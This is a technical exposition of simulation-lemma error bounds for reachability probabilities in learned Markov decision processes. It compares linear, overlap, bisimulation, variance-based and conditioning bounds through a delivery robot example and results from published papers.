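Most work on the simulation lemma concerns controllers that collect a reward at every step. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each leg it starts. An error on the first of ten legs can affect up to nine later rewards, an error on the second can affect eight, and so on. If the one-step error is e on every leg, the bound on the error in total reward is e · (9 + 8 + … + 0) = 45e. For a horizon of H steps, the bound is e · H(H − 1)/2. It grows quadratically with H because there are H chances to make an error and each error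 can affect up to H − 1 later rewards.

Reachability also fits the reward framework, with a reward of 1 when the run first enters B and 0 otherwise. A run can collect this reward only once, so the value never exceeds 1, no matter how many steps remain. Each of the H steps therefore adds at most e to the error, and the bound is H · e. For ten steps that is 10e instead of 45e, and for a hundred steps it is 100e instead of 4,950e.

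The same difference appears with discounted rewards, where a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, for some γ below 1. Here 1/(1 − γ) replaces the horizon. If the total variation distance is at most e everywhere, the standard bound, as Lobel and Parr give it, is γe/(1 − γ)². Stanford University's *CS234 ProblemSession1 Solutions* assume all values lie between 0 and 1, and their bound has only one factor of 1/(1 − γ).

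Jiang calls the growth of the error linear, while *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it quadratic and gives this as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model. Both describe the same kind of bound, but Jiang writes the largest possible value as a separate factor and counts only the accumulation of errors over time. For reachability that factor is 1, so the growth is linear whether or not the factor is included.

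Practitioners often report that errors in learned models compound much faster than this. Jiang suggests that the cause is the kind of one-step error they minimise. Many of these models predict a single next state, such as an image, and are trained to reduce the distance between the predicted and actual images. A small distance between images doesn't imply a small total variation distance, so the lemma's condition may not hold. The delivery robot's model avoids this problem because the radii around its observed frequencies are measured in total variation distance.

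### From rewards to temporal logic

Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced the simulation lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for an agent exploring an unknown MDP. The agent must decide when it has tried the actions in a state often enough to rely on its estimates there. They measured model error by α, the largest error in any single transition probability, and asked how small α must be for the return over T steps to be accurate to within ε.

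Kearns and Singh prove the lemma by comparing the probabilities of whole paths instead of single steps. They call a transition small if its probability is at most β. In a model with N states, a run of T steps takes a small transition with probability at most βNT. On all other runs, each transition probability has a relative error of at most α/β, so the probability of the whole path is off by a factor between (1 − α/β)ᵀ and (1 + α/β)ᵀ. Lowering β reduces the contribution of runs with small transitions but increases the relative error on the others. They balance these effects by setting β = √α, which requires α to be on the order of (ε/(NTG))², where G is the largest possible return. Since statistical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, the number of visits needed at each state grows with the fourth power of NTG/ε.

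Fu and Topcu adapted the lemma to temporal logic, a language for tasks such as "visit these three areas repeatedly and never enter an unsafe cell". They combine each state of the MDP with the state of an automaton that tracks progress on the task. The probability of completing the task then equals the probability of reaching a certain set of combined states. Their lemma requires every learned transition probability to be within ε/(NT) of the true one, and both models to have the same support. Then, for every controller and starting state, the probability of reaching the set within T steps differs by at most ε between the models.

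Because the proof replaces the model one step at a time, it requires each transition probability to be accurate to within ε/(NT), whereas the path argument required the square of that. The number of visits required at each pair therefore grows with the square of NT/ε instead of the fourth power. The factor N comes from adding up the sizes of the errors over all next states. The total variation distance is only half this sum, because the positive and negative errors in a distribution cancel, so the lemma's conditions actually guarantee ε/2.

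For the robot, accuracy to within 0.05 over ten legs would require an error of at most 0.05/(2 · 10) = 0.0025 per leg under Fu and Topcu's condition. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this with a failure probability of 0.025 per corridor after about 350,000 legs in each corridor. The uniform bound H · max e allows an error of 0.005 per leg, which takes about 88,000 legs per corridor.

The size of the automaton doesn't affect the required accuracy, because the MDP's next state determines the automaton's next state and there are no extra probabilities to estimate. A complicated task may still need a longer horizon. The condition on the support is specific to temporal logic, where the set of target states can depend on which transitions are possible. The identity holds without this condition when B is fixed, as it is for the robot's crash state.

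Fu and Topcu use the lemma in an algorithm that explores until every state is known. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting controller's probability of success within T steps is within 3ε of the best achievable without a time limit. One ε covers the effect of stopping after T steps, and the other two cover the error from choosing the controller on the learned model. The number of samples is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

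The statistical part of this result has a gap. To decide whether a transition is known, the algorithm multiplies the critical value of a confidence interval by the variance of the estimate instead of its standard deviation, which determines the interval's width. The variance is much smaller, so the algorithm stops too early. The experiments fit this explanation. On an example with eight states, halving the overall tolerance from 0.02 to 0.01 roughly doubled the number of steps, from 136,403 to 274,968, but halving the width of a confidence interval should take about four times as many.

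With the standard deviation, a transition with probability one half would need more than a billion visits to meet the stricter tolerance. The algorithm also applies the confidence level to each transition separately, so a joint guarantee would require splitting δ among them. Neither problem affects the lemma, which takes the model's accuracy as given.

The controllers in these experiments were nevertheless close to optimal. The largest loss in success probability was 0.00445, in a run with a tolerance of 0.05. Fu and Topcu attribute such small losses to the looseness of the lemma's bound. But small losses are a poor test of the bound, because a controller can be nearly optimal even if the success probability computed for it from the learned model is wrong.

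### First-order estimates and their limits

The true value V is the only quantity we can't calculate in the version of the identity with learned-model visits. Replacing V with V̂ gives an estimate of how sensitive the result is to each transition probability. The omitted part is the product of the one-step error and the difference between V and V̂, so it is negligible when both are small.

In *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems*, Su and Rosenblum (2013) develop this approach for Markov chains without a time limit. Each uncertain next-state distribution has a reference value, such as the observed frequencies. They calculate a condition number for each one, which is the rate at which the reachability probability can change as the distribution moves away from its reference. It equals half the expected number of visits to the state the distribution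 belongs to, times the difference between the largest and smallest V̂ among that state's next states. The half appears because they measure distance as twice the total variation distance.

Unlike the visit-weighted bound, the condition number discounts errors that hardly matter. If all next states have nearly the same probability of reaching B, even a large error in the transition probabilities has little effect. Condition numbers are therefore useful for finding the estimates that most need more data.

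However, condition numbers give a guarantee only in the limit of vanishingly small errors. Su and Rosenblum tested them on Zeroconf, a protocol in which a device picks a network address and sends up to four probes to check that no other device is using it. In the reference model, a probe gets no reply with probability 0.25, and the device avoids an address collision with probability 0.999024. When they raised the no-reply probability to 0.253, the condition number predicted a change of at most 0.000047, but the actual change was 0.000048. They conclude that condition numbers predict the bounds "adequately, although not rigorously".

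The discrepancy grows with the size of the error. If the no-reply probability were 0.35, the collision probability would rise by 0.0028, but the first-order estimate of the rise is only 0.0016. A collision requires four missing replies in a row, so its probability rises increasingly fast as replies become less reliable, and the tangent at the reference value lies below the true curve. A first-order estimate is a guarantee only if we can also bound the terms it omits, or know that the curve bends in the safe direction over the whole range that the error radius allows.

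Su and Rosenblum let only the non-zero transition probabilities vary, so a transition missing from the logs keeps its estimated probability of 0. The crash probability in corridor S would therefore stay at 0, and so would the estimated error for the always-S controller. If the engineer adds the crash as a possible outcome, the sensitivity over ten legs is 10, and multiplying it by Hoeffding's radius gives 1.48 again.

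## How the error grows with a finite horizon

The linear bound H · e reached 1.48 for the always-S controller because it counts some missions more than once. We can pair 1,000 missions in the learned model with 1,000 in the real system. Each pair starts at the junction, and we coordinate the two missions' random outcomes so that they stay together as often as possible. With Hoeffding's radius of 0.148, at most 148 pairs separate on the first leg. The linear bound adds another 148 for the second leg, but only the 852 pairs still together can separate then, so at most 126 more do. After ten legs, about 202 pairs are still together in the worst case, so the two crash probabilities differ by at most 0.798.

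### The overlap argument

Lobel and Parr prove this in general by tracking the overlap of two distributions p and p̂. The overlap is the sum of min(p(s), p̂(s)) over all states s, which equals one minus the total variation distance. We assume here that a run that enters B stays there, so the distribution at step H determines the reachability probability.

After t steps, the true and learned runs share a probability of mₜ(s) = min(pₜ(s), p̂ₜ(s)) in state s. On the next step, this shared probability moves according to P in one model and P̂ in the other. Those two next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − e, so the runs still share at least (1 − e) · mₜ(s) afterwards. Adding this up over all states shows that at least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap survives each step. The overlap is 1 at the start, so it is at least (1 − e)^H after H steps, which gives

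|V̂ − V| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H.

As in the linear bound, e has to cover only the pairs that the controller can reach in the learned model, because the shared probability in a state never exceeds the learned model's probability of being in that state.

For always-S, the Clopper-Pearson radius now gives an error bound of 0.35 instead of 0.43, and the confidence sequence gives 0.56 instead of 0.80. For always-M, the overlap bound is 0.025, slightly worse than the 0.024 from multiplying the radius by the expected number of visits, because the overlap bound doesn't account for missions that end early in the learned model. Both bounds hold whenever the radii are correct, so the engineer can use the smaller one.

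### A two-state example that meets the bound

Lobel and Parr's main theorem is about discounted rewards between 0 and 1 at every step. If the rewards are known, the values in the two models differ by at most

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)) = γe / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γe)).

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.02, the standard bound on the difference in value, γe/(1 − γ)², is 198, although no value can exceed 100. The new bound is 66. If the rewards are also uncertain, by up to r, the numerator of the second fraction becomes 1 − r. For a finite horizon without discounting, the theorem's bound is the sum of 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ over the steps at which the controller collects rewards. A reachability task depends only on where the run is at the end, so its bound is the single term at t = H, which is 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ.

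Lobel and Parr compare two small models to show that the theorem's bound cannot be improved. In the first, a good state and a bad state each lead back to themselves, and the good state gives a reward of 1 per step. The second is the same except that the good state leads to the bad one with probability e. The good state's values in the two models are 1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)), and their difference equals the bound. The error acts like a stronger discount, because discounting is equivalent to ending the run with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the extra transition raises that probability to 1 − γ(1 − e).

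Corridor S is the same example for reachability. The learned model has no crashes there, but if the true crash probability is e per leg, a mission of H legs crashes with probability 1 − (1 − e)^H. An engineer who knows only the radius therefore can't give a smaller bound than this for always-S.

The linear bound is the first term of the expansion

1 − (1 − e)^H = He − (H(H − 1)/2) · e² + …

This linear bound is the tangent to the overlap bound at e = 0, and no smaller multiple of e is a valid bound for all small errors. Lobel and Parr recover the standard discounted bound from their own bound in the same way.

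| Largest radius e | Bound | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Linear | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | Overlap | 0.00996 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | Linear | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | Overlap | 0.096 | 0.63 | 0.99996 |
| 0.1 | Linear | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | Overlap | 0.65 | 0.99997 | above 0.99999 |

The overlap bound depends almost entirely on the product He. The overlap and linear bounds nearly agree when He is small, and neither is useful when it is large. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a paper on world models for machine-learning agents, caps the linear bound at 1. The capped bound exceeds the overlap bound by at most 0.37, with the largest gap at He = 1.

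The improvement also saves little data. If the error over 100 steps must be at most 0.05, the linear bound allows a radius of 0.0005 and the overlap bound allows 0.000513. The larger radius reduces the necessary visits by about 5%.

### The same bound from approximate bisimulation

Researchers in formal verification had already found the finite-horizon bound while studying when a small model can replace a large one. They call two states ε-bisimilar if the states have the same labels, such as "crashed", and their transitions match up to an error of ε. This means that if either state moves into some set of states with probability p, the other must move with probability at least p − ε into states that are ε-bisimilar to those in the set.

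If all radii are correct and at most e, each state of the learned model is e-bisimilar to the same state of the true model, because the two models' probabilities for any set of next states differ by at most e. The definition of e-bisimilarity also allows the two models to have different states, unlike the simulation lemma.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that if two states are ε-bisimilar, the probability of any event that depends only on the labels seen over k steps differs by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. They also mention the simpler but looser bound kε. The result covers reachability and other events, such as a robot visiting a charging station before the depot. The proof pairs the transitions of the two states so that all but ε of the probability leads to matching states, then applies the same reasoning to the remaining k −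 1 steps. Because one transition may have to be split among several partners, they need an extension of Hall's theorem, which gives the conditions for a complete matching to exist.

They show that the bound is tight with an example equivalent to corridor S. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) restates the theorem and meets the bound exactly with a chain of differently labelled states. The worst case can therefore come from many separate errors in the same direction, as well as from one wrong estimate used repeatedly. The paper adds that the bound quickly approaches 1 as the number of steps grows, so it is unsuitable for long horizons.

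The bound can be far too large for a particular pair of states. In an example from Bian and Abate, one system flips a fair coin on its first step and reveals the result on the second, while another flips the coin only on the second step. An observer sees exactly the same behaviour from both, but the starting states are not ε-bisimilar for any ε below 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the bound on the difference after two steps is 0.75.

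Their weather example has a smaller gap. Its state consists of whether it rained today and the humidity, a continuous variable that they divide into 1,000 cells. With ε = 0.001, the simplified model gives a probability of 0.3654 for two consecutive rainy days within the next three, with an error guaranteed to be at most 0.003. The exact probability is 0.3658, so the actual error is 0.0004, about a seventh of the guarantee.

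The bound also applies to systems that spend a random time in each state. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2025) converts such a system into one with discrete steps and uses Bian and Abate's theorem to bound the probability of reaching a goal before a deadline. A separate tolerance covers errors in how quickly the system leaves each state.

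### The variance of a yes-or-no outcome

Errors in a learned model come from random sampling, and their size depends on the variance of the sampled quantity. Suppose the engineer fixed the controller before seeing the logs, and the logs contain n visits to every pair it uses. The sampling error in the average of V over the next state is then typically around √(Var/n), where Var is the variance of V at the next state. V lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4, and each step's error is typically at most 1/(2√n). Summing over H steps gives H/(2√n), which again grows linearly with the horizon.

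However, the variance cannot be 1/4 at every step. As a run unfolds, the probability that it will reach B changes with its current state and the number of steps left. It starts at V(s₀, H) and ends at 1 or 0. Each step changes it by a random amount whose average is zero given everything so far, so the variances of the changes add up to the variance of the final outcome. With V short for V(s₀, H), this means

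Σₜ Σₛ pₜ(s) · Var[V(s′, H − t − 1)] = V(1 − V) ≤ 1/4.

A longer task divides the same total variance among more steps. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the standard deviations of H steps whose variances add up to at most 1/4 can add up to at most √H/2. The typical error is therefore at most about

½ · √(H/n), instead of ½ · H/√n.

For H = 100 and n = 10,000, H/√n is 1 and √(H/n) is 0.1. With the factor of one half included, using √(H/n) instead of H/√n lowers the error estimate from 0.5 to 0.05.

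Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, use the same two steps to analyse controllers learned from logs. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove the result for a fixed controller whose total reward is at most 1, which includes reachability. Their bound is √(1/(K · d)) up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of logged runs and d is the smallest fraction of the data that belongs to any one pair. Each run has H steps, so the rarest pair has n = H · K · d visits, and the bound equals √(H/n). They describe it as nearly independent of the horizon because, for a fixed number of runs, longer runs supply more transitions, which offsets the larger error. They also prove that no estimator can improve on this rate for every MDP, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

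The error can be smaller for particular tasks. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives guarantees whose leading term scales with the standard deviation of the controller's total reward. For reachability this is √(V(1 − V)), which is small when B is a rare failure. If V = 0.01, the estimate of 0.05 above falls to 0.01, which is still as large as the failure probability.

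Steps without randomness contribute no variance. Yin and Wang point out that the number of random steps determines the leading error in a partly deterministic system. If only 10 of the 100 steps have uncertain outcomes, the Cauchy-Schwarz argument gives √10 instead of √100.

### The terms that remain

The 0.05 is a typical error, but a certificate needs a bound that holds with high confidence. Bernstein's inequality, the known-variance version of the empirical Bernstein bound, provides one. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the average of n values between 0 and 1 is within √(2L · Var/n) + L/(3n) of its expected value, where L = ln(2/δ′).

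There is another complication. The version of the simulation lemma that the engineer can calculate uses visits in the learned model, while the variance formula uses visits in the true system. With learned-model visits, the variances add up to a total W, which equals V(1 − V) plus V̂ − V plus a weighted sum of the one-step errors in the average of V². Ren and colleagues control the last part by repeating the argument for V², V⁴ and so on. A shorter route gives explicit constants for reachability. Squaring numbers between 0 and 1 at most doubles the differences between them, so the variance of V² is at most four times that of V. This leads to the inequalities

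|V̂ − V| ≤ √(2LH/n) · √W + HL/(3n),

W ≤ 1/4 + 3√(2LH/n) · √W + 2HL/(3n).

Solving the second for W and substituting the result into the first gives

|V̂ − V| ≤ √(HL/(2n)) + 7.5 · HL/n.

The second term shrinks like 1/n, faster than the first term's 1/√n, but it can still be larger. The following table is for a 100-step task with two state-action pairs, two possible next states for each pair, and 95% overall confidence. Bernstein's inequality has to hold for V and V² at each pair and each number of steps left. That makes 400 applications, so L = ln(16,000) ≈ 9.7. The linear and overlap bounds use Hoeffding's radius.

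| Visits to each pair | Linear | Overlap | Variance: leading term | Variance: lower-order term | Variance: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.48 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.070 | 0.073 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.029 |

With 10,000 visits, the variance bound is looser than the overlap bound, even though its leading term is much smaller. With a million visits, it is almost five times tighter. A more careful proof would reduce the constant 7.5, but a term of order HL/n would remain, because a pair with no crashes in n visits may still have a crash probability of about L/n. Over H steps, this adds up to roughly HL/n. This is the situation in corridor S, so the variance argument can't improve its certificate.

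Lower-order terms can be much worse in related problems. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) calculate the burn-in cost of earlier methods, which is the amount of data a method needs before its leading term dominates. They consider controllers learned from logs in systems whose transition probabilities change over time, with a reward of up to 1 per step. For one method, the burn-in cost is of order H⁹ times the number of states, times a factor for how poorly the logs cover the best controller. With a horizon of ten steps, that is on the order of a billion samples per state. Li and colleagues show that a simpler method has no burn-in cost, so the earlier requirement came from the methods and their analysis rather than from the problem itself.

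### Adversarial errors and sampling errors

The overlap bound is the tightest bound that uses only e, but sampling errors usually grow more slowly with the horizon. The worst case has an error of the full radius at every step, always in the harmful direction, and random sampling rarely produces such errors.

One reason is that the estimated crash probability per leg is most uncertain when errors in it have little effect on the estimate for the whole mission. Suppose a mission consists of 100 legs in one corridor with 10,000 logged legs. If half of all legs end in a crash, the standard deviation of the per-leg estimate is at its largest, 0.005. But almost every mission then crashes within the first few legs, so an error of 0.005 barely affects the mission's estimated crash probability. If the true crash probability per leg is 0.01, the per-leg estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.001,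 but the mission estimate has one of about 0.037. The standard deviation of the mission estimate is at most about 0.043 for any per-leg crash probability, just below the limit of 0.05 from the variance argument.

In this example, every leg uses the same estimate, so any error in it repeats on every leg. If the estimates belong to different states, their errors partly cancel, because some are too high and others too low. If the mission instead passed through 100 different corridors, each with a crash probability of 0.01 and 10,000 logged legs of its own, the standard deviation for the mission would fall from 0.037 to 0.0037.

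The error radii don't reflect this cancellation. With a 5% confidence budget split over the 100 corridors, each has a Hoeffding radius of 0.020. If the observed crash frequency is 0.01 everywhere, the radii alone allow a mission crash probability anywhere from 0 to 0.95. Reaching either end would require all 100 estimates to be wrong in the same direction. If the estimates are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the probability of that is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

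*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to improve how a simulator is trained rather than tighten the analysis of its error. That makes sense when the simulator's errors may be systematic and only a limit on their size is known. For a model built from observed frequencies, tighter analysis can still improve the bound, because the errors come from independent draws and their size depends on the variance in a known way.

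The cancellation is less reliable if the engineer chooses the controller using the same logs, because optimization tends to select controllers whose errors happen to make them look good. Ren and colleagues bound how far the chosen controller falls short of the best one in this case. The leading term of their bound is the same as for a fixed controller, but the lower-order term is multiplied by the number of states.

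## Reachability without a time limit

Neither finite-horizon bound is useful when the horizon is infinite, because for any positive error radius e, the linear bound H · e grows without limit and the overlap bound 1 − (1 − e)^H approaches 1 as H increases. But many tasks without a time limit end after a moderate number of steps, and errors after that point cannot affect the outcome.

Suppose a dispatcher ends the delivery robot's mission with probability 0.1 after each leg without a crash, so the mission can last arbitrarily long. In the learned model, a robot that always uses corridor M averages 9.2 legs per mission and crashes during the mission with probability 0.092. A robot that always uses S averages ten legs and crashes with probability 0.

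### Expected steps until the outcome is decided

We call a state decided if the probability of reaching B from it is the same in the true and learned models. The crash state is decided because this probability is 1 in both models, and the end of the mission is decided because it is 0 in both. The junction J is undecided.

The simulation lemma replaces the true model with the learned one step by step. We can stop replacing as soon as the run enters a decided state, because the rest of the run contributes the same probability in both models. If runs in the learned model reach a decided state with probability 1, this gives

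|V̂ − V| ≤ Σ d̂(s) · e(s, π(s)) ≤ T̂ · max e(s, π(s)),

where s ranges over the undecided states, d̂(s) is the expected number of visits to s in the learned model, and T̂ is the expected number of steps before the run reaches a decided state. T̂ replaces H. With the Clopper-Pearson radii, the error bounds are 9.2 · 0.0025 ≈ 0.023 for M and 10 · 0.043 = 0.43 for S. If S really had a crash probability of 0.043 per leg, the mission would end in a crash with probability 0.31, so the bound for S is not far from the worst case.

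A state has to be decided in the real system too, and the learned model is not always enough to establish this. The model contains no crashes in S, so under the always-S controller the robot appears never to crash from J. If the engineer classified J as decided for that reason, the bound would be 0.

### The conditioning theorem

A cruder bound needs less information about the learned model. Assume that both models have the same support in every state under the controller, and let R be the set of states outside B from which a run can reach B. For a number of steps ℓ, the conditioning Cond is the probability of leaving R within ℓ steps, starting from the state in R where this probability is smallest. Some ℓ no larger than the number of states makes Cond positive, because a shortest path to B never visits a state twice. If η is the largest sum of absolute differences between the two models'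 next-state probabilities in any state, then

|V̂ − V| ≤ ℓη / Cond.

The proof divides the run into blocks of ℓ steps. Let E(t) be the largest difference, over all starting states in R, between the two models' probabilities of reaching B within t steps. Changing the model during the first block alone changes this probability by at most ℓη. By the end of the block, the run has left R with probability at least Cond. It is then either in B or in a state that cannot reach B, so the models agree about the rest. If it is still in R, the remaining difference is at most E(t − ℓ). Therefore

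E(t) ≤ ℓη + (1 − Cond) · E(t − ℓ).

Applying this inequality repeatedly gives ℓη · (1 + (1 − Cond) + (1 − Cond)² + …), which sums to ℓη/Cond. The result holds for every t, so it also holds without a time limit. The theorem is symmetric in the two models, so the engineer can calculate Cond from the learned model.

In terms of the error radius e, η = 2e, which gives a bound of 2ℓe/Cond. The proof also gives the tighter bound ℓe/Cond, because changing the model for ℓ steps changes a reachability probability by at most ℓe, for the same reason as in the simulation lemma.

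The ratio ℓ/Cond is an upper bound on T̂. Each block of ℓ steps ends the undecided part of the run with probability at least Cond, so the expected number of blocks is at most 1/Cond. This bound can be loose. Suppose a robot leaves a region only after five successful steps in a row, each with probability one half, and the last one leads to either the goal or a dead end. Then ℓ = 5, Cond = 1/32 and ℓ/Cond = 160, but the robot needs only 62 steps on average. Solving the linear equations for the expected visits would make the certificate more than twice as tight in this example.

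We can also remove from R any states that reach B with probability 1, because in a finite Markov chain whether this probability is 1 depends only on the support. If we kept them, a long but certain route to the goal would weaken the bound even though errors along it have no effect.

### Two rare exits

A state with two rare exits shows how much a small error can matter. At each step, the run enters B with probability τ, enters a dead end with probability τ, and otherwise stays where it is. The two exits are equally likely, so the true reachability probability is 1/2. Suppose the learned model underestimates the first exit by η/2 and overestimates the second by the same amount. Its reachability probability is

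(τ − η/2) / (2τ) = 1/2 − η/(4τ).

Here ℓ = 1 and Cond = 2τ, so the theorem's bound is η/(2τ), twice the true error of η/(4τ). If τ = η = 0.01, the learned exit probabilities are 0.005 and 0.015, and the learned reachability probability is 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the error is 0.25 and the bound is 0.5. With e = 0.005, the improved bound ℓe/Cond equals the true error, so no better bound is possible from e and Cond alone. Spork and colleagues also show that an existing bound on the difference in unbounded reachability between ε-bisimilar states is tight.

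The run stays undecided for 50 steps on average, so an error of 0.005 per step grows to 0.25. If τ were 0.0051, the same error radius would allow a learned reachability probability of about 0.01. For any positive radius, a rare enough exit can make the learned probability almost worthless, even if the engineer knows the support.

The theorem requires η to cover the errors in all of a state's transitions together. If the engineer collects data until every observed frequency is within ε of the true probability, η = ε can still be too small. Even with two next states, the absolute errors can add up to 2ε. With k next states, the total variation distance can be as large as ε⌊k/2⌋.

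The factor of two that we saved by using e partly compensates for this mistake. The bound ℓε/Cond remains correct with up to three next states if the limits on all the frequencies hold at once, but it can fail with four or more. For ten next states, the engineer would have to estimate each frequency five times as accurately, which takes about 25 times as many visits. Using the error radius for the whole distribution avoids these extra visits.

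### When a transition is missing

If missions in corridor S end only with a crash, omitting the crash transition from the estimated model changes the probability of eventually crashing from 1 to 0, even if the chance of a crash is only one in a billion per leg. The conditioning theorem excludes this case by requiring the true and estimated models to have the same support.

A model learned from observed frequencies can omit real transitions but never adds false ones. If it contains a path to B, the real system does too, so V̂ > 0 implies V > 0. However, V̂ = 0 doesn't imply V = 0, because a path to B may not have been observed, and V̂ = 1 doesn't imply V = 1, because a path to a dead end may not have been observed.

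If the engineer knows the support, Laplace smoothing restores the missing transitions by adding a small number to the count of every possible next state. Adding 0.1 to both counts in corridor S gives a crash probability of 0.1/100.2, or about 0.001, instead of 0. If the dispatcher never ended the mission, the smoothed model would give an eventual crash a probability of 1, which is correct if a crash in S is possible.

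Smoothing does not help with the two rare exits, where the reachability probability depends on the ratio of the exit probabilities. If neither exit had appeared in the logs, adding the same number to both counts would give an estimate of 1/2, whatever the true ratio.

### End components and intervals that include zero

A missing transition does the most damage when it is the only way out of part of the model. An end component is a set of states, with at least one action for each, in which a controller can stay forever and travel from any state to any other. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the start state leads to the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a pair of states that only lead to each other.

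The algorithm calculates lower and upper bounds on the reachability probability, starting from 0 and 1 for states outside the goal. In each round, a state's new upper bound is the average of the upper bounds at its next states. Each state in the pair gets its upper bound from the other, so both stay at 1, and the bounds for the start state stay at 0.5 and 1 forever. Merging the pair into a single state with value 0 makes both bounds for the start state converge to 0.5. In a learned model, however, the pair may have an exit that is missing from the logs, so setting its value to 0 could be wrong.

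The same issue arises with interval MDPs, in which each transition probability can lie anywhere in a known interval. In the analysis, an opponent, usually called nature, picks the worst probabilities within these intervals. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call such a model stable if every transition is impossible or has a positive lower limit. Nature can change the probabilities in a stable model but cannot remove a transition, so the states that reach B with probability 0 or 1 are the same as in an ordinary MDP with the same support.

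The choice of confidence interval can determine whether a model is stable. For the 9,900 legs in M, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the crash probability is 0.0079 to 0.0125. If the mission never ends, every value in this interval makes the mission's crash probability exactly 1. Hoeffding's interval for the same legs is 0 to 0.0249, which includes zero, so the mission's crash probability could be either 0 or 1. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit is positive whenever the logs contain at least one crash. But a single recorded crash proves that the transition exists, so the engineer can rule out zero whichever interval they use.

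Bahmani and colleagues argue that models learned from experience are naturally stable because every observed transition has a positive probability. This holds if the logs contain every possible transition and the intervals for them exclude zero. The interval for crashes in S runs from 0 to 0.043, so a model that allows for the unseen crash is unstable.

Unstable models also complicate tasks such as visiting a target infinitely often. In an ordinary MDP, the best probability of success equals the best probability of reaching a state from which success is certain. Bahmani and colleagues show that this equality can fail if nature can remove transitions. In their example, one action guarantees success with probability 2/3, but no controller can guarantee reaching a state of certain success with probability above 1/3. The two differ because nature can keep sending the run back to the same state,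 and a run that returns there forever succeeds without reaching a state of certain success. A calculation based only on reaching those states would give a guarantee of 1/3 instead of 2/3.

Their experiments use stable models with up to 14.9 million transitions, built from simulations of a drone and a spacecraft. They note that sampling gives stable models when the engineer knows a system's linear dynamics but not the noise distribution. If the dynamics are nonlinear and the engineer knows only a limit on how quickly they vary, the intervals may include zero.

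### How long a run takes to settle

Engineers can avoid assumptions about individual transitions if they know how quickly the system settles into its long-run behaviour. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, measure this speed with the ε-recurrence time T. It is the smallest number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state of some inescapable component twice. An inescapable component is a set of states that a run never leaves once it enters, and in which every state can be reached from every other.

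Like Fu and Topcu, they require every learned transition probability to be within ε/(NT) of the true one, where N is the number of states. The learned model must also contain no false transitions, which is guaranteed when its probabilities are estimated from observed frequencies. They prove that the two models' probabilities of completing the task then differ by at most 3ε. One ε covers the difference between the models over the first T steps. The other 2ε covers runs in the learned model that have not settled by then, since its probability of settling within T steps may be lower than the true model's by ε.

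The recurrence time includes steps after a reachability problem is decided, because it also has to cover tasks such as visiting two places repeatedly. More importantly, T is a property of the true system, so the engineer has to supply it, whereas T̂ can be calculated from the learned model.

Using only the number of states N and the smallest positive transition probability p_min, Perez and colleagues show that the recurrence time T is at most 2N · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^N). This bound grows exponentially with N because the worst case requires the run to follow one particular path of N unlikely steps. One of their test problems is a small grid with a trap, where the task is to visit two cells repeatedly. It has 12 states when the state includes progress on the task. For ε = 0.05, its recurrence time is 19, but with p_min = 0.2 the formula gives a bound of about 22 billion.

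Even with T = 19, their theorem requires about 71 million visits to each state-action pair to find a controller within 0.3 of the best success probability with 90% confidence. Every controller learned from this much data in their experiments was optimal, and they suggest that the requirement may be larger than necessary. Most of it comes from the factor N in ε/(NT), which is there because the bound allows for every state as a possible next state. An action in the grid has at most three next states, so requiring a total variation distance of ε/T would take about 575,000 visits. As in Fu and Topcu's algorithm, the confidence level applies to one transition at a time, but correcting this changes only the logarithm.

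When p_min is unknown, Palasamudram and colleagues replace it with a series of guesses. At stage k, they assume p_min is at least 1/2^k and use the same number as the tolerance and the permitted failure probability. The guess is eventually correct, and the failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. Once the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best controller and the next best, every successful stage produces an optimal controller.

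The algorithm cannot detect when its guess has become correct, so it cannot issue a certificate at any particular stage. The experiments show a related gap between finding a good controller and proving that it is good. Across nine benchmark problems, the controllers stopped improving at a median stage of 2. In one of these problems, the dining philosophers problem, where several processes compete for shared resources, the bounds on the success probability only began to converge around stage 16.

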